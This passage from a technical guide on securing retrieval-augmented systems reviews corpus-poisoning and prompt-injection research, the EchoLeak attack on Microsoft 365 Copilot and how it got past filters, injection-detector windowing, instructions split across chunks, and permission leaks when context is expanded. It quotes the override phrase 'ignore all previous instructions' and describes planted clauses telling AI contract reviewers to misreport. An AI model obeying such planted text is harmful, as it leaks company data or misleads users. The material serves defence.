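*Rag and Roll* (2024) tested this with 119 questions and a collection of 3,119 genuine documents, to which it added one document containing a false answer. When the attracting text stood directly before the false answer, the system gave only the false answer in 27% of cases, averaged over the attacks. When it stood at the start of the document, the figure was 18%, about the same as the 19% for a false document with no attracting text. The likely reason is that splitting separated the attracting text from the false answer, as the paper had warned it could.

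Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how often a search retrieves planted instructions. They took 100 questions from each of eleven public collections and planted one item per question. Without added text, the instructions never reached the top five results. Adding a phrase of five to ten tokens, tuned to the question and the embedding model, almost always put them in the top five in seven of the collections. Preparing the phrase cost about $0.21 per question with an OpenAI embedding model.

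These results apply to an attacker who can guess the question and test against the embedding model the target system uses. When Chang and colleagues tuned a phrase on a small open model and tried it against OpenAI's, it was retrieved only 10% of the time. Phrases tuned on OpenAI's model transferred much better, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the models tested.

The study didn't split documents, but one result is relevant to chunking. With OpenAI's embeddings, a phrase that worked 80% of the time at the start of a text almost never worked when it began about twenty tokens in. A splitter that shifts a passage within its chunk could therefore disrupt an attack by accident. This protection is weak, because most of the other models were far less sensitive to position, and a phrase tuned for the end of the text still worked 60% of the time with OpenAI's embeddings.

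#### Competition from genuine text

A planted chunk also has to outscore genuine ones. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document. On a medical collection where every attack succeeded, this similarity averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for successful attacks and was as high as 0.82 for failed ones. Neither the size of the collection nor the length of its documents made a noticeable difference.

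*SilentRetrieval* (2026) did find that as its Wikipedia collection grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of attacks that put planted text in the top ten results fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. The attacker's success rate in changing the answer fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, perhaps because the model also received more genuine evidence.

The two findings are compatible. Chang and colleagues compared collections on different subjects, where a large collection may contain little about a given question. *SilentRetrieval* enlarged a collection with more text from the same encyclopedia, which probably added passages that competed with the planted text. Even so, making the collection 210 times as large lowered retrieval by only 12 points.

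Splitting also determines how well the company's own chunks match a question, and so how well they compete with planted ones. A chunk containing only the expenses policy would probably match a question about invoices better than one that also contains text from the supplier's e-mail, so a planted chunk would be less likely to be retrieved. Nobody seems to have tested separating text this way as a defence, but it takes no extra work if the engineer already splits at section boundaries.

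### Poisoning attacks against a full pipeline

Many studies of corpus poisoning search whole documents and skip the reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared that setting with a pipeline that splits documents, searches the chunks and reranks the results. They used three sets of questions: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from more than one article. Six models wrote the answers: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Qwen2.5-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

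The paper tests three published attacks and a new one. The published attacks are designed to make the planted document as a whole match the question. The new attack is designed with chunking and reranking in mind, so each passage of its document makes sense and supports the false answer by itself. The table gives the range of attack success rates across all models and question sets.

| Attack | Search alone | With chunking and reranking |
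|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Chunk-aware attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG fell from 88% to 13%, while the chunk-aware attack stayed at 92%. The attacker in this test did not know the exact chunk size but had access to models similar to those in the target system.

#### How much of the match survives in one chunk

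To measure what splitting does before the reranker runs, Nie and colleagues define a signal retention rate. It compares the best match among a planted document's chunks with the match of the whole document:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\ s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here s is the similarity score, q is the question, D is the planted document, and c is any chunk of D. If the document scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.24, the rate is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30.

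They calculated this rate for 100 documents per attack on Natural Questions. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG and 0.34 for the RAG Paradox, compared with 0.81 for the chunk-aware attack. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.7 for the older attacks and 0.95 for the chunk-aware attack. In their tests, rerankers reliably promoted chunks with a rate of at least 0.70. At 128 characters, every document from the older attacks fell below that level, as did 7% of the chunk-aware documents.

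This is the study's clearest evidence that splitting itself weakens older attacks, since the measure involves no reranker. However, the measure doesn't show whether the best-matching chunk contains the false answer. A document could have a high rate and still fail because the splitter put the matching words in one chunk and the false answer in another.

The low figure for PoisonedRAG is also surprising. Nie and colleagues tested the version for attackers without access to the search model's internals. That version puts the question itself into the planted document, as Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) explain in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. The questions in Natural Questions average about nine words, which would normally fit in 128 characters, so at least one chunk should often match the question well. Another group should repeat this measurement before anyone relies on it.

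#### What the fall from 88% to 13% can show

The second pipeline added chunking and reranking together, so the comparison doesn't show that chunking stops most poisoning. Some of the 75-point fall may come from the reranker, which ranks passages higher when they answer the question directly.

The best evidence on the effect of chunk size alone is a test in which Nie and colleagues ran the chunk-aware attack at different chunk sizes with the same retrievers and rerankers. With ordinary embedding, the attack succeeded about 80–86% of the time at 128 characters and 88–94% at 512, so cutting chunks to a quarter of their length lowered the success rate by roughly ten points. The older attacks might lose more, judging by their retention rates.

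A further test suggests that both components contribute to the attack's success. When Nie and colleagues removed the preparation for rerankers, success on GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. When they removed the preparation for shifting chunk boundaries, their table shows a 31-point drop to 61%, but their text describes an 11-point drop. Until they resolve that discrepancy, we can't tell from these results how much each component contributed.

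At about four characters per token, the 128-, 256- and 512-character chunks are roughly 32, 64 and 128 tokens, far below the defaults at AWS and OpenAI. With those defaults, a planted document might fit in a single chunk and would not be split.

Several of the language models are old (Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B date from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024), but the age of the three retrievers is a bigger concern. Contriever, ANCE and DPR are several years old, and newer retrievers might respond differently to short fragments. The language models' age probably matters less because each older attack became much less effective with all six, which suggests that most of the loss occurred before the text reached them.

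Attackers can adapt, which is the most important limit on the result. Small chunks and a reranker may stop documents written for a simpler system, which helps if attackers reuse old material. But the full pipeline gave almost no protection against an attacker who expected the documents to be split. Nie and colleagues also tested their attack against four published defences, and it still succeeded 65–86% of the time.

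#### Late chunking

Late chunking lowered the chunk-aware attack's success by about ten percentage points at 128 characters, to 70–77%. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, because each chunk's embedding also reflects the rest of the document. At 512 characters the difference nearly disappeared.

Late chunking is supposed to dilute a planted passage with the text around it, but this is a poor reason to adopt it. An attacker who wrote the whole document also controls the surrounding text, and late chunking made ordinary retrieval worse in tests described earlier.

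### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails, files and chats. To exploit the vulnerability, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an outsider could send an e-mail containing instructions and wait for an employee to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve it.

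The attacker instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack also got past Microsoft's injection detector, its removal of outside links and its restrictions on where images could come from.

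A short e-mail on one subject would be retrieved for only a few questions, so Aim Labs sent a long one that covered many subjects employees ask about, such as leave and induction, and put the instructions under each. If the company's system splits such an e-mail, it indexes each chunk with its own embedding, which gives the e-mail many chances to match a question.

Splitting planted text into more chunks gives the attacker more chances to have one retrieved. If each chunk reaches the top-k for 2% of employees' questions, independently of the others, at least one of 20 chunks reaches it for 33% of questions. If the chunks all match different questions, the total is 40%. Smaller chunks give the attacker more entries from the same text, since a 4,000-token e-mail makes eight 512-token chunks or 32 chunks of 128 tokens, but they help only if each still contains a complete instruction.

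Chunking's role in the real attack is uncertain. Ravia assumes "for simplicity" that Copilot searched a vector database, and acknowledges that Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate and no comparison with a shorter message.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and that public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

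### Limiting what one sender can contribute

EchoLeak suggests that a company could defend itself by limiting how much of the index, and of each prompt, any one outsider can fill. This defence doesn't depend on finding the right chunk size. The limits below follow from the attacks described above, but none of the studies covered here tested them.

#### Limits on the index

The first limit applies when a message arrives. If the system indexes at most three chunks from an outside e-mail, the 33% chance in the example falls to 6%. But employees then can't search the rest of a long, genuine message. A company that receives contracts or technical reports by e-mail might allow more chunks for known correspondents, or hold long messages until an employee files them.

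The limit has to apply to each sender as well as each message because, as Ravia notes, an attacker could send several e-mails instead of one long one. An attacker could also use many addresses, which are easy to get, so the company needs an overall limit on text from senders it doesn't know.

Another option is to give each outside message a single embedding. A message about twenty subjects would then match none of them strongly, so dilution would work against the attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues use averaging in a related defence called RAGPart:

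1. Divide a document into N fragments and embed each one.
2. Average the embeddings for every combination of k fragments.
3. Search with each set of averages, and keep the documents that appear most often in the results.

With five fragments in combinations of three, a single planted fragment appears in six of the ten combinations and makes up a third of the average in each of those six. The RAGPart paper reports that RAGPart and a companion method consistently reduced attack success in tests on two collections, with four attacks and four retrievers. Ordinary chunking has the opposite effect because it lets a planted fragment be ranked on its own.

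Averaging the embeddings of a message's fragments makes planted text harder to retrieve only when most of the fragments are about something else. An attacker can largely avoid this effect by writing the whole message about one subject. Averaging also makes a genuine e-mail with one useful paragraph harder to find. Some embedding models accept only 512 tokens, so a system using one would have to average parts of a long message anyway.

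#### Limits on each answer

A second limit, applied when the search returns its results, would allow only one chunk from each outside source. In *Rag and Roll*, one planted document supplied an average of 1.8 to 2.6 of the retrieved chunks, depending on the attack. The limit would leave more places for genuine text that contradicts the planted document.

The system should apply this limit before it cuts the list to k results, and fetch extra candidates to replace the chunks the limit removes. Otherwise the attacker's surplus chunks still push out genuine ones. Trusted documents shouldn't have the same limit, because an employee's question may need three chunks of the handbook.

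This limit would not have stopped EchoLeak, which needed only one chunk in the prompt, because even a limit of one would have let that chunk in. The limit is more useful against false facts, where the model compares several passages, than against instructions that need to appear only once. A company worried about both also needs to apply the limit to the index.

#### Ranking outside mail separately

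Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter separation. The system would divide its sources into tiers by trust, answer from one tier at a time, use internal sources by default, and search outside material only when the user explicitly asks. They based this on public accounts of EchoLeak and did not test the proposal. They also mention reports that Microsoft's fixes include options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts.

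The system would search company policy and outside mail separately. For a question about how to pay an invoice, it would search only company policy. For a question about what the supplier wrote last week, it would search outside mail and say in the answer that the information came from there. A planted chunk could not then displace the company's policy, however well it matched the question.

Searching both and always reserving one place for the best outside result could make an attack easier. The planted chunk would only have to outscore other outside mail, not the company's own documents, and Chang and colleagues found that weak competition makes a search easy to attack. If the system reserves a place, it should leave it empty unless the user's question calls for correspondence. A minimum similarity score helps keep out irrelevant mail, but not text tuned to match the question.

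Separate ranking also makes the system less useful when an answer needs both kinds of source. For example, an employee may want to know whether a supplier's new payment terms comply with company policy. The system could retrieve the policy first and then the supplier's message, and keep the two apart in the prompt, but any instructions in the supplier's message would still reach the model. The company would then have to rely on a detector or restrict what the model can do after reading outside text.

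The limits and the separate search both depend on an accurate author field. If the index lists the company as the author of the whole handbook, neither will apply to the supplier's e-mail pasted into it.

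## Where to scan for manipulative text

An injection detector scores how likely a stretch of text is to contain instructions aimed at a language model. It works from the wording, so it may catch an instruction in the supplier's e-mail even if the index wrongly lists the company as the author. An engineer can run the detector on the whole document before splitting, on each chunk at indexing, or on the assembled prompt just before the model reads it.

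### Three places to scan

| Scanning point | What the detector can see | What it misses | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, before splitting | Hidden text and formatting; text on both sides of every future cut | The user's question; text from other documents | Once per version of the document |
| Each chunk, at indexing | The text that the search can return | Text beyond the chunk's edges; formatting that the parser removed | Once per chunk, and again after re-splitting |
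| Assembled prompt | The question and all the retrieved chunks together | Formatting; parts of the documents that the search did not return | For every question |

Only a scan of the original file can check its formatting. A web page may contain an off-screen sentence, but once a parser converts the page to plain text, that sentence looks like any other. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can neutralise hidden and off-screen text before indexing. It can also remove zero-width characters, which are invisible but can split a word that a detector would otherwise recognise.

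Scanning each chunk at indexing is convenient because the system already handles chunks one at a time. It also works for an old index whose source files are gone. But the detector's input then depends on where the splitter cuts the text. In the earlier example, 128-token splitting cut the supplier's fraudulent notice into pieces of 32 and 28 tokens. The detector would score each piece alone, while the model would receive the whole notice if the search returned both chunks. The detector would also miss a warning in the previous chunk that a hostile-looking message is a training example.

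A scan of the assembled prompt can take the question into account. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) proposes a small detector that runs at this stage and reads the question together with the retrieved text. This is sensible because a request to forward a file may be harmless in one task and suspicious in another.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing a detector the user's request helps. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two general-purpose models the request along with the data that an AI agent's tools returned. With false alarms held to 1%, the models caught 54–78% of planted instructions on two benchmarks. The best specialised detector, which did not see the request, caught 82% and 100%. Liu also passed the request to a small detector called Sheltron, in a way its developer doesn't document. Sheltron's false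 alarms rose from 11% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to 70% on the other.

### The detector window and the chunk

The detector window is the stretch of text that a detector scores at one time, and its length can be set separately from the chunk length. A system that passes each chunk to a detector makes the two lengths the same by default, but the best length for search may be wrong for detection.

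Of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, ten read at most 512 tokens at a time, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048. When run as their developers document, eleven ignore everything beyond their limit. The other four, Sheltron and Meta's three Prompt Guard models, split long input into windows and keep the highest score.

A detector that ignores text beyond its input limit can pass a document after checking only a small part of it. Given the whole 2,000-token handbook, a 512-token detector of this kind would check only about the first quarter, which is all leave policy, and miss the supplier's e-mail. With OpenAI's default 800-token chunks, it would skip the last 36% of every full chunk.

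A chunk that seems to fit may be too long for the detector, because models divide text into tokens differently. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) split the same 683 contracts into 10,054 windows with one detector's tokenizer and 12,185 with another's, or 21% more. A chunk that measures 512 tokens for the embedding model could therefore be about 620 tokens for the detector.

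It is safer to run the detector on its own windows over the whole document and copy the positions of flagged text to the chunks, as with private details. The windows should overlap. If 512-token windows overlap by 64 tokens, any instruction of up to 65 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. A 20,480-token document needs 46 of these windows, compared with 40 without overlap.

### How small windows multiply false alarms

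A system usually flags a document if any of its windows scores above a threshold. Suppose each window of a harmless document has a probability p of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm over N windows is then

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table gives this chance when each window errs 1% of the time.

| Document length | 512-token windows | 256-token windows | 128-token windows |
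|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 20,480 tokens | 33% | 55% | 80% |

These rates produce far more false alarms than real detections because few documents contain attacks. If ten of 10,000 documents are hostile and every document has 20,480 tokens, a detector with 512-token windows raises about 3,300 false alarms.

A stricter threshold can bring the rate down. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, turn the formula around to find the error rate that each window may have. For a document-level rate of α, it is

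$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

To wrongly flag only 1% of harmless 20,480-token documents, a detector can wrongly flag at most about one window in 4,000 if windows are 512 tokens long, or one in 16,000 if they are 128 tokens long. A threshold that strict misses more manipulative instructions. It also gives attackers a reason to put their text in long documents, where an instruction must score higher to be flagged.

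Scanning less text also reduces false alarms. Only the supplier's e-mail in the handbook came from an outsider, and it fits in one 512-token window, while the whole handbook needs four. Scanning only the e-mail lowers the chance of a false alarm from 3.9% to 1%. This approach relies on correct author labels, and it would miss text that an attacker adds through an employee's account.

False alarms remove 1% of the text on average if the system withholds only the flagged windows, compared with a third of the long documents if it withholds whole documents. But a withheld window may contain the exception to a rule, so a person should review flagged text in the company's own policies before the system removes it.

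#### How well the formula fits

The formula assumes that the detector's errors on different windows are independent. Windows from one document share a subject, style and format, so a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge others. False alarms then cluster in fewer documents. If the detector always misjudged either all of a document's windows or none of them, the false-alarm rate per document would be 1% at every window size.

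The formula also assumes that p stays the same when the window shrinks or the text changes, but it often doesn't. When Heimann and colleagues scored harmless contract text at different lengths, the share that the first Prompt Guard model flagged fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. With very small windows, this detector would be far less accurate than the formula predicts.

Szczepaniak and colleagues provide a good test of the arithmetic. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for instructions that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user saying "thanks". It scores 15-word windows that start every five words, and the document's score is the highest of these. They tested it on 500 harmless and 500 hostile documents of each length.

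The table compares the measured false alarms with the formula's predictions, using a 2% error rate per window, which fits the results. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a random hostile document scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Words | Windows | False alarms, measured | False alarms, formula | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% | 0.9999 |
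| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

At 2,000 words, DeFuse still ranked hostile documents above harmless ones almost every time, but its default threshold flagged every harmless document. With the threshold raised just enough to avoid every false alarm in the test, it still caught 97% of the attacks. That result is better than it would be in practice, because the threshold was chosen using the test documents.

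The close fit is probably due in part to how Szczepaniak and colleagues made the documents. They cut them from a pool of e-mails, so a long document could contain several unrelated messages. Errors across those messages would be more independent than errors within a single report.

The formula fits whole documents from other sources less well. With a threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless Enron e-mails, DeFuse flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports. The paper attributes these higher rates to the number of windows. But the formula gives an error rate per window that ranges from roughly 0.14% for government reports to 0.49% for a collection of web pages, so the type of text seems to matter too.

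ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, flagged 61% of the private contracts that Heimann and colleagues tested and 43% of the public ones, even though the public contracts had more windows on average (21.0 against 14.7) and would be expected to be flagged more often. For some detectors, differences between contracts accounted for most of the variation in scores, and the planted text accounted for almost none.

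DeFuse has the narrow purpose of catching conditional instructions. In its developers' tests, it caught 88% of those built from unfamiliar parts, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The developers did not test it against attackers who reword the condition to avoid detection.

### How large windows hide a short instruction

Larger windows raise fewer false alarms, but they make a short instruction harder to detect because more ordinary text surrounds it. The same dilution weakens a chunk's embedding.

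Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in *LongPIBench* on four tasks with long inputs: reviewing research papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising e-mail. They created 100 documents per task, thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long, and planted text that posed as a message from someone in authority. In a conference submission, for example, the planted text was a fake message from the organisers demanding a high score.

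The table shows the range of error rates across the four tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT detector | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector | 0% | 100% |
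| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues then divided each input into segments, ran the detector on each one, and flagged the whole input if the detector flagged any segment. With larger segments, most detectors missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms. No detector achieved a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms, so adjusting the segment size alone did not make any of them reliable.

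In the benchmark's code reviews, planted instructions succeeded 53% of the time at the beginning of a document and 87% at the end. A detector that scans only the start of a long document would therefore miss the instructions most likely to succeed.

Some of these error rates differ sharply from those in other studies. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at least 41% of harmless documents on every LongPIBench task, but at most 1% of the contracts in the study by Heimann and colleagues. ProtectAI's detector raised no false alarms on LongPIBench but many on the contracts. The type of text and the handling of long inputs could both contribute to these differences. Error rates measured on other documents are therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will perform on a company's own.

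#### The contract study

Heimann and colleagues at Ivo AI studied software that reviews contracts. A supplier that writes a contract may add a clause telling any AI reviewer to record that the contract contains no service commitments. Such a clause is hard to distinguish from legitimate text because ordinary contracts are also full of commands.

Eleven detectors scanned 683 private contracts and 510 public ones. Nine read 512-token chunks, and the other two read 2,048 tokens. The worst flagged 92% of the clean private contracts, and two flagged every public contract. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model raised no false alarms but caught almost none of the planted instructions. No detector beat a list of five text patterns on both false alarms and attacks caught.

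To measure dilution, they scored each planted instruction by itself and then inside 60 private contracts. The table covers four blunt instructions, like "ignore all previous instructions", and contracts that the detector had not flagged before they added the instruction. The last column shows how often the detector flagged the same contracts after they added harmless text.

| Detector | Instructions flagged alone | Flagged inside a contract | Harmless additions flagged |
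|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 38% |

The percentages inside contracts cover only the instructions that the detector recognised when they were shown alone, so the drop to 2% is due to the surrounding text. Window size doesn't explain the differences between detectors. Horizon Labs' detector reads 2,048 tokens, four times as many as the others in the table, yet it found nearly all of these instructions. Its developer trained it on instructions planted in documents. But it also flagged 38% of the contracts with harmless additions, so it was partly reacting to the edit.

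Smaller windows can reduce dilution, but they can't help a detector that doesn't recognise an instruction. When Heimann and colleagues wrote five instructions in the style of contract clauses, ProtectAI v1 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of them, even when they scanned each one alone. Many detectors depend heavily on stock phrases. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" to a sentence raised Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.04 to 0.94.

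*Confidently Wrong* (2026) also found detectors that missed planted instructions in short inputs. The inputs had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, so they all fit within the detectors' 512-token windows. Neither truncation nor hundreds of tokens of surrounding text can explain those misses.

### Using a language model as the detector

Heimann and colleagues also asked two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, whether each chunk contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. They prompted the models to consider whom an instruction addressed and what effect it would have.

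These models did far better than the specialised detectors while reading the same 512-token chunks. Opus flagged no clean contracts, and it scored every contract higher with a planted instruction than without one. Haiku did so about 97–98% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 89–90% for the best specialised detector. The models also caught some clauses that give no instruction but claim that lawyers have already settled the question. The specialised detectors could not reliably identify these clauses.

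Haiku's main weakness was a harmless instruction that asked AI reviewers to include the contract's date in their summaries. It flagged this text 80% of the time. To correct such errors cheaply, Heimann and colleagues combined the models:

1. Haiku reads every chunk.
2. Opus reads only the chunks that Haiku flags.
3. The system flags the contract if Opus agrees.

In a test on 60 private contracts, the combination of Haiku and Opus caught 90% of the planted instructions, with no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless instruction. It cost 6.5 times less than Opus alone and about 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. Opus can't recover an attack that Haiku misses, so the combination can't catch more attacks than Haiku does.

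The study did not measure delay. The typical contract had 13 chunks, so the system must call Haiku 13 times before anyone can use the document. These calls are a small burden at indexing but would be a nuisance if repeated for every question. Heimann and colleagues wrote both the detection prompt and the main set of attacks, so independent tests may give worse results. Liu's much smaller general-purpose models, with a different prompt, missed at least a fifth of the attacks.

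A model that accepts long inputs still needs limits on how much it reads at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's detection of false statements planted in documents fell sharply in a large-batch test. The evidence is weak because the "large" batches had eight documents and one of the "small" ones had seven, so batch size may not be the main cause. The test also used false statements instead of instructions.

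A prompted detector also reads the hostile text and could follow instructions in it. The detector should therefore have no access to tools or private data, and the system should accept only a verdict from it.

### Instructions divided among chunks

An attacker can split an instruction across chunks so that no single chunk looks hostile. For example, one supplier e-mail might say that payments should follow "the current notice", and another might contain a notice with an account number. Each could be ordinary correspondence, but if a search returns both, the model may combine them into an instruction to pay that account.

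In *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026), attacks with divided instructions succeeded against AI agents 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for an undivided baseline.

Manipulative text can be split across chunks that may each be harmless alone, so a better chunk detector can't solve the problem. Scanning whole documents helps only if all the pieces are in the same document and the same detector window. Pieces from separate documents first appear together in the assembled prompt.

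Even in the assembled prompt, a small detection window may separate the two halves of a split instruction. Suppose the prompt contains eight 256-token chunks in random order, and two of them contain the halves. A detector with 512-token windows processes the chunks in pairs, so the chance that both halves fall in the same window is one in seven, or 14%. A window must be at least 2,048 tokens long to guarantee that it contains both, which brings back the problem of dilution.

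### Scanning the prompt and limiting the model

A scan of the assembled prompt works best as a second check, after the system has scanned the documents. The detector should receive all the retrieved text together, with the question for context. The scan should exclude the system's own instructions to the model, since a detector that looks for instructions may flag them.

False alarms are more disruptive when a detector scans prompts, because each one interrupts somebody's work. If the detector divides a 2,048-token prompt into four windows and wrongly flags 1% of them, it stops about 39 of every 1,000 harmless questions. A company can reduce the disruption by scanning only prompts that contain outside text, and by removing a flagged chunk and answering from the rest instead of refusing.

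Shorter prompts also help the model resist instructions that the detector misses. Liu and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, by having it review research papers. The attack never succeeded when the model received only the abstract. It succeeded 2% of the time when the model received two more sections, and 78% of the time when it received the full paper. Keeping retrieved text short therefore protects against planted instructions as well as accidental disclosure.

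None of the three scans will reliably catch a false statement that contains no instruction. *CleanBase* (2026) found that general detectors had limited success against malicious documents in RAG collections. These detectors judge each document in isolation, and many rely on finding explicit instructions, which an attacker may not need.

The system therefore has to limit what the model can do after reading outside text, whether or not a detector flags the text. Liu recommends combining detectors with such limits. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that restricts which instructions a model may follow based on their source, then checks the output for signs of a successful attack. Its input screen reads only the user's message, so the later layers have to handle planted text in retrieved documents.

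Source labels are a simple basis for these limits. Under the strictest-label rule, a prompt that contains one untrusted chunk is untrusted. The system can then let the model answer the question but block it from sending messages, changing payment details or loading images from outside addresses unless a person approves. These limits apply equally to whole instructions, instructions split across chunks and false statements, because they depend on correct labels, not on recognising the attack.

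Blocking actions doesn't stop the model from giving an employee the wrong account number, which the employee may then use. The answer should show that the number came from a supplier's e-mail, and the prompt should include the company's rule on new bank details.

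## Adding surrounding text after retrieval without crossing a boundary

A permission filter checks the chunks that match a question, but many systems then add neighboring chunks, the whole section, or passages from linked documents, often to recover an exception that the splitter cut off. Unless the system checks the added text too, it may give the model text that the user isn't allowed to read.

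Suppose the company first cuts the handbook at label changes, as recommended earlier, and then into chunks of up to 512 tokens. An employee asks how many days of leave carry over to next year. The search returns tokens 513 to 900, which contain only leave policy, and the filter correctly lets them through. Every label in the index is right, but the system then looks up the chunk's parent document and puts the whole handbook in the prompt, including the entire pay table, along with the supplier's e-mail.

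### Parent sections and neighbouring chunks

Systems often search small chunks but return the larger sections that contain them, called parents. They do this because a small chunk has a more specific embedding and a larger section gives the model more context. The risk of crossing a boundary depends on how the system forms the parents.

*Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) merges consecutive sections into a parent until their total length reaches a limit, then splits each parent into smaller chunks for searching. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the method would merge the handbook's 900-token leave policy with the pay table, creating a 1,100-token parent that crosses a permission boundary. The second parent would combine the expenses policy with the supplier's e-mail, which crosses a trust boundary. Ending a parent at every label change would avoid both problems.

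The same system indexes footnotes separately, and a match on a footnote also retrieves every parent linked to it. If a footnote defining "basic salary" applies to both the leave policy and the pay table, an employee who is allowed to read the footnote would receive both sections.

Adding neighbouring chunks causes a similar problem near each boundary. If a system adds w chunks on each side of a match, a match on any of up to 2w readable chunks can bring in part of a given restricted passage. The table gives this number for the handbook's pay table, starting with the case where chunks are cut at label changes.

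| Chunks added on each side | Chunks of up to 512 tokens | Chunks of up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 readable chunks | 2 of 16 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 16 |

Four 128-token neighbours cover about as much of the document as one 512-token neighbour, and with either setting, expansion reaches the pay table from half of the readable chunks. Smaller chunks look safer here only because each neighbour adds less text.

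Another method, section expansion, adds the other chunks that share the matched chunk's heading path. This is safe if everything under a heading has the same label, but not if the leave policy and the pay table both come under "Pay and leave". *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) argues that systems sometimes need text from other sections too. A question about all types of leave may need text on annual, sick and home leave, which can be in separate sections under one parent heading. A wider search like this is more likely to cross a boundary.

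Headings can be restricted too. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) puts the full chain of headings in front of each chunk, which helps preserve warnings such as "Superseded". But a path such as "Redundancies planned for June > Leave during notice" would reveal the redundancies to anyone allowed to read the leave rules. Each heading needs its own label, and the system should leave out any heading the user is not allowed to see.

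D-RAC also merges small adjacent sections and uses a language model to group the text blocks into chunks. It puts any blocks the model leaves out into a fallback chunk so no text is lost. An engineer who uses this design with mixed documents should check labels when the system merges sections and again when it builds the fallback chunk.

### Checking each added piece

The system should check every piece before fetching its text. *Privacy Conductor* gives a fixed procedure for the check:

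1. Deny access if the requester has no active role.
2. Deny it if that role has no authority in its context.
3. Deny it if the document does not list the role among those permitted.
4. If the document is about a particular person and its sensitivity level requires an assignment, deny access unless the requester has an assignment to that person.
5. Otherwise, permit access.

The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the rule that produced the decision, which gives an auditor a record of why each piece was included or excluded. It was designed for whole documents, but it works equally well for chunks with their own labels. It needs no language model, so checking 24 pieces instead of eight should add little computation.

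Software that guesses confidentiality from the wording of the question is a poor safeguard. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work by Byun and colleagues in which a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. Adding surrounding text often brings in subjects the question never mentioned, such as salaries when the question was about leave.

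#### Leaving a gap

If the system isn't allowed to add the pay table, it can stop there or skip to the expenses policy on the other side. Stopping is usually better, because text beyond a boundary is less likely to be about the question. If the system skips, it must mark the gap. Otherwise the expenses policy would seem to follow directly from the leave policy, and a phrase such as "the grades above" would seem to refer to the wrong text.

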